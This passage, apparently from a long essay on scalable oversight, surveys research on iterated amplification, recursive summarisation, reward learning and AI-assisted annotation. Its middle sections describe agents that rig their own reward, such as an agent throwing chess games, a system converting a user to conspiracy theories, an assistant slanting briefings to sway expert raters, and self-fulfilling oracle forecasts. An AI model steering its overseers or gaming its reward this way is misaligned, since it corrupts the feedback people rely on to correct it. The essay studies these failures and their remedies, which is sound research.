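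Bootstrapping without any lookups is more fragile. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on two million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written in reverse order. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, then trained on its own answers mixed with the earlier data. The model reached 100 digits almost without error, although nobody split the problems or corrected the answers. The same procedure failed on multiplication and on finding the shortest path through a maze. Wrong answers entered the training data, made the next model worse and led to more wrong answers, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Filtering the answers by length and by majority vote stopped it.

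So a model that starts from a fixed set of correct examples can sometimes extend its own abilities a long way, provided it makes few mistakes at each new level. A majority vote helps when the mistakes are scattered, but it wouldn't help with a misconception that most of the answers share. A panel of doctors would be likely to pick up this kind of shared misconception from a briefing.

### Fallible people and tasks that resist splitting

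The AI safety writer Wei Dai has argued that people are an unsafe component. Their intuitions come from a narrow range of situations and may fail when an AI system presents something far outside that range. If so, an argument that assumes humans are safe, then shows step by step that humans with AI helpers stay safe, would start from a false assumption. In iterated amplification, one bad reply from the model X might be enough to mislead the human H, and X would then be trained on H's answer.

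In his reply, Christiano distinguishes the people who train the system from the users it later serves. Trainers can learn to make fewer mistakes, and developers can arrange the work so that the remaining mistakes do less harm. For example, they can show each person only a small piece of the task, which leaves little room for manipulation. He thinks people restricted in this way would still contribute much more than hand-written rules could. But he accepts that the restriction replaces the original overseer with an impoverished one who can respond only to perhaps the billion most common queries.

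Dai objected to this defence that people know many things they can't put into words, and may be able to use that knowledge only when they see the whole task. A doctor, for example, can sense that something is wrong with a patient's story without being able to say which sentence raised the suspicion. This knowledge includes how to be *corrigible*, which in Christiano's usage means genuinely trying to help and remaining open to correction. If H can't pass that on in small pieces, X won't learn it. The objection won $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest Christiano held for criticism of his own approach, though he thought it reasonable but not decisive. Another $3,000 went to a comment arguing that it is harder than it seems to combine many manipulable parts into a system less manipulable than any of them.

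*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that it is hard to scale human decomposition to complex tasks. It proposes training a stronger AI system to split these tasks into parts that a human-level AI could judge. That would require less human work, but it would move one of the jobs through which H adds information to X's side. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) does not split tasks. It relies on experts in separate fields, who may not know the right answer but can rule out a wrong one in their own field.

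Christiano and colleagues answer that the split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their answer is still a useful target. The copies can work one after another, and unlike people in an organisation, they have no careers or rival interests to protect. X doesn't need to follow the split either, since it learns only from the final answers and may find a shortcut that handles the problem as a whole. These are good reasons to think modest help would be enough, but they assume that "10% better" means closer to the truth. Where no external measure exists, the copies could instead become 10% better at producing answers that H finds convincing.

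### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried the approach on a real task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), training versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At every level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two. People needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as they needed for one of the smaller tasks.

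Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. The help people received concerned easier questions, and the chain ended in passages short enough to judge without help. Unlike the 2018 experiments, the method used reinforcement learning on a reward model of people's choices. However, it treated each summary as a separate episode and passed no reward back to the summaries it was built from.

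Wu and colleagues tested the model by having two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate its summaries from 1 to 7. The largest model's summaries got a 6 in just over 5% of cases and a 5 in more than 15%. On average, they were far worse than human summaries. Many read like lists of events. Scores for whole books were well below those for any single level, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulated errors.

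A mistake in summarizing *Pride and Prejudice* shows how such an error gets in. In one passage, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. The raters could easily have accepted this, because Wu and colleagues told them to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. At higher levels, that text consisted of the model's own earlier summaries, which became the standard for its later ones. A rater who saw "hand in marriage" there would have had to prefer a summary that kept the proposal to one that left it out as doubtful.

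The case poses a problem for Christiano's defence against manipulation. Showing each person only a small piece leaves less room for a misleading message, but it also removes the context that would expose an honest mistake. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters consult the book, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. That would restore an outside check at every level, much as the program could still use lookups at every level of the permutation task. They decided against it because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, and because it would have complicated their software and the raters' work. Current models can read whole novels at once, which largely removes the first obstacle.

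Training on all levels of the tree also did no better than training on the lowest two, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Raters agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor help may have made their judgments a worse training target. Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck, so the result is only weak evidence that the bootstrapping itself had stalled.

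### Tests with raters in 2026

Two recent studies helped raters by splitting their task into subtasks, but neither trained a model on the verdicts. In both, the AI model split the task and did most of the work of combining the results, whereas Christiano's original design leaves both jobs to the human, H.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini divide each question into parts, answer them and report its confidence in each answer. Raters answered the parts where its confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined the answers. On the questions where the model had been least sure overall, this raised accuracy by 10 percentage points for fact-checking with search, 25 for understanding long texts and 18 for very hard academic questions. It made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues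 think the model divided up the subject matter of a conversation and neglected whether somebody in it was lying. The samples were small, with about 30 questions each for fact-checking and long texts and about 10 in each deception set, so the exact gains mean little. The explanation is still plausible, and if it's right, more careful answers to the subtasks couldn't fix the problem.

Raters in the study by Shi and colleagues used a similar method, with Gemini as the assistant. Committees of three were right 64.5% of the time with its help and 62.5% without it. Gemini alone was right about 63.4% of the time, according to the study's other figures. Iterated amplification needs the person and the model together to be more accurate than the model alone, and here they were, by about one percentage point.

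On questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, the committees were right 36.2% of the time without help and only 21.8% with it. On questions that Gemini got right, help raised their accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Multiplying these rates by how often Gemini was right or wrong gives the following shares of all questions.

| | Committee corrects Gemini | Committee replaces a right answer with a wrong one | Net gain over Gemini |
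|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 13.2% | 14.2% | −1.0% |
| With subtasks | about 8.0% | about 6.9% | about +1.1% |

Raters spoiled fewer good answers but also caught fewer bad ones, for a small net gain. A model trained on these verdicts would improve slightly on average but would learn to repeat more of its existing mistakes than if it were trained on the unassisted committees' verdicts. Comparing the two conditions doesn't establish cause and effect, and on two of the eight datasets Gemini could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted.

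One possible reason is that the raters, who were meant to supply missing pieces, mostly looked over finished ones. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it had left nothing blank. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's own judgement before showing any advice, or showing evidence without the model's verdict. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps more of the work with people by breaking a complex task into a tree of small decisions and having the user select or rank options at each one. The user's choices add information at every step, although the model still decides which options to offer.

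## A formal model of learners that influence their own reward

An assistant that decides which options or evidence people see can influence what they ask of it. Armstrong and colleagues study a very simple version of this, in which an agent learns its reward function by asking somebody and can choose whom to ask. A *reward function* gives a number to everything that might happen, so it determines what the agent tries to achieve. They ask when such an agent is finding out its goal rather than choosing it.

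### A child asks for career advice

In the paper's example, a child is unsure whether to value becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer decides which career to value. The banker reward function, R_B, gives a reward of 10, while the doctor reward function, R_D, gives only 1 because success as a doctor is harder to achieve. A child who only wants a high reward would therefore prefer the answer "banker".

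The child's action (asking the mother or the father) and the answer make up a *history*, h. A *reward-learning process*, ρ, is a rule that assigns a probability, P(R | h, ρ), to each possible reward function R after each complete history. Here, R_B has probability 1 if either parent says "banker", and R_D has probability 1 if either says "doctor".

This rule stays the same throughout, while the child's *prior*, ξ, varies. The prior describes what the child believes, before asking, about how the parents would answer.

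| What the child believes | Effect of choosing a parent | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Can change the answer, but the child can't predict how | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

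To define these terms, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R.

Let π be the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. A process is *unriggable* if the expected value of e(h),

Σ_h P(h | h₀, π, ξ) · e(h),

is the same for every policy, whatever history h₀ the agent starts from. Otherwise it is *riggable*. With independent parents, asking either one gives an average of ½R_B + ½R_D. In the last row of the table, asking the mother gives R_B and asking the father gives R_D, so the child is really choosing a career.

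*Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post introducing the research, explains this through conservation of expected evidence, the principle that you can't expect an honest investigation to push your beliefs in a particular direction. Before you look at a tossed coin, heads and tails are equally likely, and looking makes you certain of one. If you turn the coin to heads yourself, you also become certain, but you knew in advance which way your belief would move.

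*Uninfluenceable* is a stronger condition. It requires a rule, η, that ties reward functions to possible worlds, μ, so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

The last factor is the agent's belief about which world it is in. The agent's actions can affect what it learns about the world, but not which reward function belongs to that world. If the parents agree, η returns the career they both favour.

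No such rule exists for independent parents. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the process becomes certain of R_B while this world is still possible, so η would have to assign R_B to this world. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", η would have to assign R_D to the same world. The child can't improve its overall chance of hearing "banker", but in this world its choice of parent determines its career.

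### Why a rigging agent accepts losses

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's actions drop out of the average over possible worlds. The reverse isn't true, and an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without changing which side it plays, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

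A partial converse holds. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, as long as the set of possible worlds is large enough. There are usually far more worlds than histories, which leaves plenty of freedom in choosing η. For the independent parents, the original four worlds are enough, but the reward functions become strange. The reward is 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D when both parents favour banking, and 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D when they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother could be in the world where both parents favour banking or the one where only the mother does, and the average of the two rewards is R_B.

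Processes with the same averages lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the chess player has an uninfluenceable counterpart that would also play to lose. Being uninfluenceable therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible goal.

A riggable process can also lead a learner to choose an action that is worse under every possible reward function. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both reward functions. Under R_B, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 10. Under R_D, the scores are 0 and 1. But the child's choice also decides which reward function counts. Asking the mother leads to R_B and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to R_D and a score of 1. The child therefore asks the mother, even though that is the worse action under both reward functions.

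Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy on an unriggable process can't suffer this guaranteed loss. In such a process, the average reward function is the same whatever the agent does, so a policy that is better under every candidate reward function is also better on average.

They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages would lead the agent to accept a guaranteed loss. The proof starts from a point where two actions lead to different average reward functions. It relabels these functions so that the one reached by the first action gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 2 for the second, while the one reached by the second action gives −1 for the first and 0 for the second. The agent compares the 1 it would get from the first action with the 0 it would get from the second,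 and takes the first, although the second would have been better by 1 under either reward function. Whether a riggable agent actually accepts such losses therefore depends on its particular reward functions.

### Results in a small grid world

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example on a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each turn reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, its reward function is half R_B and half R_D.

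They trained a standard agent by trial and error, running each setup 1,000 times. They also trained a *counterfactual agent*, whose reward function is whatever the mother would say if asked. The table's true scores also use the mother's answer.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its nominal score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
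| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it must hear her answer before R_B counts fully. The four extra turns this takes reduce its reward by 0.4. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking because an answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. It goes for the money instead and counts half its value, for a total of 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, although the money is worth nothing to an aspiring doctor.

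When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It scores 9.7 or 0.7 in the two cases where the mother would have agreed with him and −0.3 in the two where she would not, for an average of 2.45. This average depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. If they had chosen the father's instead, the true score would also have averaged 5.2.

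### Choosing a briefing

An assistant that writes a briefing for experts is in a similar position to the child choosing a parent. Suppose a panel of doctors is deciding whether to grade clinical answers mainly on thoroughness or on clear, short advice. The model being trained writes their briefing, and its answers currently average 0.8 by the first standard and 0.5 by the second. If every plausible briefing would lead the doctors to the same standard, the model can't influence its reward function. If different briefings would lead to different standards and the model can predict which standard each will lead to, the process is riggable, and the model can get a higher reward by arguing for thoroughness.

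Experience can make an unriggable process riggable. If both parents are equally likely to give either answer, the child's expected reward is 5.5 whichever parent it asks. If the child learns that the mother says "banker" 60% of the time, the expected reward from asking her rises to 6.4. Similarly, a model trained on past verdicts may learn which briefings sway a panel, even though the experts and the procedure haven't changed.

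Useful help can make a process riggable too. Suppose the assistant knows of a trial that shows a treatment plan to be dangerous, and the doctors don't. They'll reject the plan if the briefing mentions the trial and accept it otherwise. The expected verdict depends on the briefing, so the process is riggable, even though the assistant is supposed to report such trials. An assistant that knows more than the experts can nearly always predict some of its effects on them. A process can therefore be riggable whether the assistant is informing people or steering them. At the other extreme, a panel that would reach the same wrong verdict after any briefing is uninfluenceable.

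The comparison is also loose because the agent in the formal model learns its reward and pursues it at the same time. Developers usually fit the reward model first, and there is no learning process to rig while it stays fixed. The closest match is direct reward, in which training rewards the assistant for the verdict. Inherited error doesn't require anyone to gain from a mistake, so theorems about agents that choose the best policy don't cover it.

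Blind-spot selection can occur even when the process is uninfluenceable. A commenter on *learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent whose reward is how much its human teacher smiles. The agent can't change this reward function, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Similarly, even if doctors settled on a grading standard that no briefing could alter, the model could still score well with answers whose errors they overlook.

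### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to pursue whatever goal someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can then write the goal itself. If the instruction refers instead to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, tampering with the envelope does not change the agent's goal.

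Formally, they choose a default policy, π, and give each world the reward function that this policy would have led to:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side. In the grid world, the default policy was to walk to the mother.

For an expert panel, the natural default is to give no AI help, which makes the panel's unassisted verdict the training target. The model then no longer gains reward by steering the panel, but the target also loses the benefit of AI help, which was the reason for the scheme. In the example of the dangerous treatment plan, the model would learn from doctors who had never heard of the trial.

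The agent also has to predict something that didn't happen. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares the counterfactual approach with *direct learning*, in which the agent treats human feedback as evidence about a fixed, true goal. A direct learner could discount a verdict that followed a slanted briefing, but only if its designers had specified how such briefings affect experts. It can't learn this from data because it never observes the true goal. The counterfactual approach avoids this difficulty if people respond the same way in the real and imagined situations, because the agent can then learn to predict their responses from examples. Both methods can require a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with a reason to seek information, possibly by unpleasant means such as interrogating the user.

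Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a way to train on counterfactual outcomes. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. On a few randomly chosen occasions, an *erasure event* hides its answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares the answer with what happened. The oracle's reward is

I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that rewards accurate forecasts, such as −(F − o)². The best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the forecast. A self-fulfilling prophecy earns nothing extra, since the oracle gets no reward when people see its answer.

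They tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the trained counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, but the actual profit is 7.8 when people see that forecast. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people do read its forecasts could forecast 10.5, which would make the profit exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle avoids this manipulation, but its forecasts are wrong when people read them.

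Rewarding only hidden forecasts would be straightforward with experts. Developers could withhold the model's briefing on 5% of questions, have the experts decide alone, and reward the model only for predicting those verdicts, though it would still be learning the unassisted verdict. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people read can be no better than the checks on the answers that stay hidden. An oracle's opinion on whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the opinion is erased unread. If developers used the results of such tests in place of the experts' verdicts, they would have a standard independent of the experts, and the model could learn to be more accurate than the panel. This would be slow and expensive, and impossible for questions that no test can settle.

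*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) attributes the safety of counterfactual oracles to the reward no longer depending on the actual state of the world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) places the erasures only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Developers then don't have to hide any real answers, but they also lose the unassisted verdicts that would show whether the imagined ones are accurate. Decoupled approval, a training rule that collects feedback on a different action from the one taken, doesn't use imagined verdicts.

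### Keeping a fixed assistant

A compromise is to train the new model towards what experts would conclude with a frozen assistant's help if the new model had never run. The default policy is then to give the experts the frozen assistant's briefing. They could still learn about the dangerous trial, and the new model couldn't affect the briefing's contents.

Freezing the assistant would stop the build-up in the toy example of drift, but it would not remove any existing error. If the experts gave a weight of 0.9 to an assistant frozen at their own score, the shift would stay at 0.02 instead of growing to 0.20. If the frozen assistant's score were 0.10 too high, the shift would be 0.11 in every round.

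If the model had never run, the experts would also have no answers from it to score. Developers could ask the experts to write answers and train the model to match them, but this would limit the model to roughly what the experts and the old assistant can do. Developers could instead learn a scoring rule from the experts' verdicts on other answers and train the model to maximise it. This would remove that limit but bring back blind-spot selection.

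The frozen assistant must also be independent of the new model. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against erasing one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would be predicting a world shaped by the second. A frozen assistant is a second oracle whose influence the developers have chosen to accept. If they later replace it with one trained on recent verdicts, the loop returns, but only with each replacement.

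"Had this model never run" is a stricter condition than keeping the model out of the discussion, because doctors who have used it for a year may have picked up its habits, much as people's own judgements of faces shifted during Glickman and Sharot's experiment. The strict condition can also block legitimate corrections. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Suppose the model's advice harms a patient and the doctors tighten their standards in response. Had the model never run, they would have had no reason to do so, and the target would leave out the correction.

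Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a process people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. But developers of a medical model would want to change the panel's instructions when they discovered a mistake.

### Whose judgement counts when people change

Freezing the assistant still doesn't explain why the views experts reach with that particular assistant's help should have authority. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this kind of question for people whose preferences change, partly because of AI. In its model, a person's *cognitive state* includes anything that affects how they evaluate an action, such as their beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function.

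In one example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at 100 once he believes the theories. A system that adds up his ratings as they occur will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead, because the gains then exceed the initial loss. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which ratings should count.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
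|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | People can get locked into old views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | Rules out improvement beyond that path and still permits some unwanted influence |
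| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't change how their views develop | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may prefer inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

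Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They liken standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. Assisted verdicts fit this description even better, since the experts judge after the briefing has influenced them. In the conspiracy example, a system that maximises final reward gains by converting Bob even when it plans only one step ahead.

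The unassisted verdict is closest to natural shifts reward, which has a weakness. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. Without AI, he never tries poetry and so keeps the ambition. A system that optimizes for that ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable. A medical model trained on unassisted verdicts could likewise keep recommending a treatment to doctors who had since read the trials and rejected it.

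ParetoUD would allow help that people welcome both before and after receiving it, such as pointing out an arithmetic mistake in a dose. On a contested question, where the experts' views after a briefing conflict with their views before it, ParetoUD may allow no help.

These small, constructed examples prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. They also concern preferences, where it may be impossible to say which version of a person is right. For a treatment plan, patients' outcomes can sometimes show whether the doctors judged better before or after the briefing, but Leike's panels on moral questions have no comparable record. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in the conspiracy example while keeping the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so we can't use the mathematics alone to decide which changes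 of mind to accept.

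## Annotators who see a model's suggestions

The agents in these formal models influence people because doing so earns them reward. An assistant can also influence verdicts without being trained to. Some of the clearest evidence comes from annotation, where people label text used to train and test models. Annotators often start from a model's suggested labels.

### Labels for conversations about vaccines

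In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied this practice with 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of them read excerpts from group conversations in New York in 2022 about COVID-19 and vaccination. They ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision. A second dataset, with 41 labels, came from conversations in Boston before the 2021 mayoral election.

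Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts in every condition, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it. The control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels from GPT-4 as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or options already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and again with the Boston conversations. Nobody had trained either model on the annotators' reactions.

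The overlap for an excerpt is the share of the model's suggested labels that the crowd also chose, or |A ∩ H| / |A|, where A is the set of labels the model suggested and H is the set the crowd chose. The table gives the average overlap for the New York excerpts.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
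| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Even when people knew the labels came from AI, the overlap at the usual threshold was at least 81%.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed test questions about equally often in all conditions. They also reported more confidence in their answers when they saw suggestions.

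Without suggestions, the crowd left out 60% of the labels that GPT-4 would have applied, but with suggestions it left out only 13–19%. A developer who trained GPT-4 on the assisted labels would therefore lose more than two-thirds of the corrections that the unassisted labels would have provided.

### A higher score for the same labels

Researchers often measure a labelling model with the *F1 score*, which combines two quantities. *Precision*, P, is the share of the model's labels that also appear in a reference set. *Recall*, R, is the share of the reference labels that the model found. Then

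F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is 1 for a perfect match and low if either quantity is low.

Suppose a model applies a label to 20 excerpts and an unassisted crowd applies it to 10, with 5 in common. Precision is 5/20, recall is 5/10 and F1 is 0.33. Another crowd sees the model's suggestions and also applies the label to 20 excerpts, 15 of which the model labeled too. Precision and recall are now both 15/20, so F1 is 0.75, although the model's labels are the same as before.

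Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted crowd's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. GPT-4's largest increase was on "Health Education & Support", where its F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

This is a small example of the circularity, because the model helps write the answer key and then scores well on it. If developers also trained the model on that key, they would mostly be teaching it to repeat its own suggestions.

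The suggestions could change research findings too. The unassisted crowd applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while the crowd that saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. An analyst would conclude from the unassisted labels that people in these conversations rarely cited data as a reason for their decision, and from the assisted labels that they did so fairly often.

The second set could be the better one. Annotators can easily overlook a label when there are 20 to consider, and agreement among unassisted annotators was only low or medium, so their majority view is an unreliable standard. But the higher agreement among assisted annotators doesn't show that they were more accurate, since they had all seen the same list.

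Taking suggestions from a different model would only partly solve the problem. Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against the unassisted crowd's. The two models' labels matched each other more closely than either model's matched people's, so labels influenced by one model would probably inflate the other's score too.

### Four policy experts

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists might resist a model's suggestions better than crowdworkers. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had already tested four international policy experts on interviews about AI policy in India. In the main test, each expert assigned topics from a list of 20 to the paragraphs of two transcripts, one unaided and the other with GPT-4's suggestions. A paragraph could have several topics.

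The researchers measured agreement between expert and model with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed rate of agreement and c the rate expected by chance. Average kappa was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96.

Kappa was higher with suggestions for every expert and every transcript, but the size of the difference varied widely. One expert went from 59.6% to 62.2% and another from 29.0% to 84.4%, though on different transcripts. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value based on 176 paragraphs per condition. But paragraphs labelled by the same person aren't independent, so a sample of four experts gives little information about the typical size of the effect.

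An earlier stage of the study shows how an assistant can mislead by omission. The experts first had to work out which topics the interviews covered. Two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and mostly merged or deleted entries instead of adding their own. The other two worked unaided. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended during the discussion. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they might never have raised it.

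Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions *anchored* the experts, meaning that they stayed too close to the first answer they saw. Higher agreement alone can't show whether the suggestions biased the experts or usefully corrected them, and neither annotation study had an independent record of the right labels to check against.

### Questions with known answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies that allowed this check. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. A language model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants gave a probability for each answer on their own, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a new probability.

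The help raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. On average, the *log-odds* they gave to the model's original answer, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, rose by 1.51 when that answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. So people could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but on average they still moved towards the wrong ones.

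Some of that movement was reasonable, because the participants knew that the model was usually right. Someone who knew that it was right 75% of the time, and had no other information, should have raised the log-odds of its answer by ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, without reading its reasoning. That makes sense if you want the right answer, but it's useless for training, because a person who always defers to the model will be right 75% of the time without ever correcting it.

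The participants were less accurate than that but more useful as teachers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants found contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. They also rejected roughly 100 of the model's 576 right answers.

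Recchia and colleagues also had half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other group (1.07 versus 1.60) and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better (73% versus 69%), and the probabilities they gave were less accurate on average. Better accuracy when the model is wrong matters for training, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

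In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 similar questions over several weeks. They recorded an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research guidelines written by GPT-4, such as a list of terms to look up. The guidelines didn't help. Freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

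Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An answer contains many claims, and people may have grown more confident in a false conclusion whenever one of those claims checked out. Offering the second wave of participants a $15 bonus for each right answer didn't prevent this.

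A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They were also right 73% of the time. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but its results give little reason to think that GPT-4's answers improved people's final judgements.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. Many may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That can raise accuracy without skill at checking the model, but it stops working as models learn the facts that people used to supply.

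Labels about community values or motives can't be checked against an answer key, but researchers can still measure anchoring by using suggestions that carry no information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this with AI judges by randomising earlier scores independently of the quality of the answers being judged. Any shift towards such a score is steering, whatever the right score may be.

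The same method would work with people. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers add one random label to each list of suggestions, and annotators choose that label 25% of the time when it is suggested and 5% of the time when it isn't. Suggesting the label then makes annotators choose it 20 percentage points more often, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The test would probably underestimate the problem, because a random label is easier to reject than a plausible mistake. The developers would also have to discard any labels that the random suggestions had made wrong.

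### Correcting labels, labelling blind or writing criteria

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) compares three ways to involve people when an AI model judges the output of other AI systems. The paper is about evaluation, but the comparison applies equally to training, where the judge's scores would become the reward.

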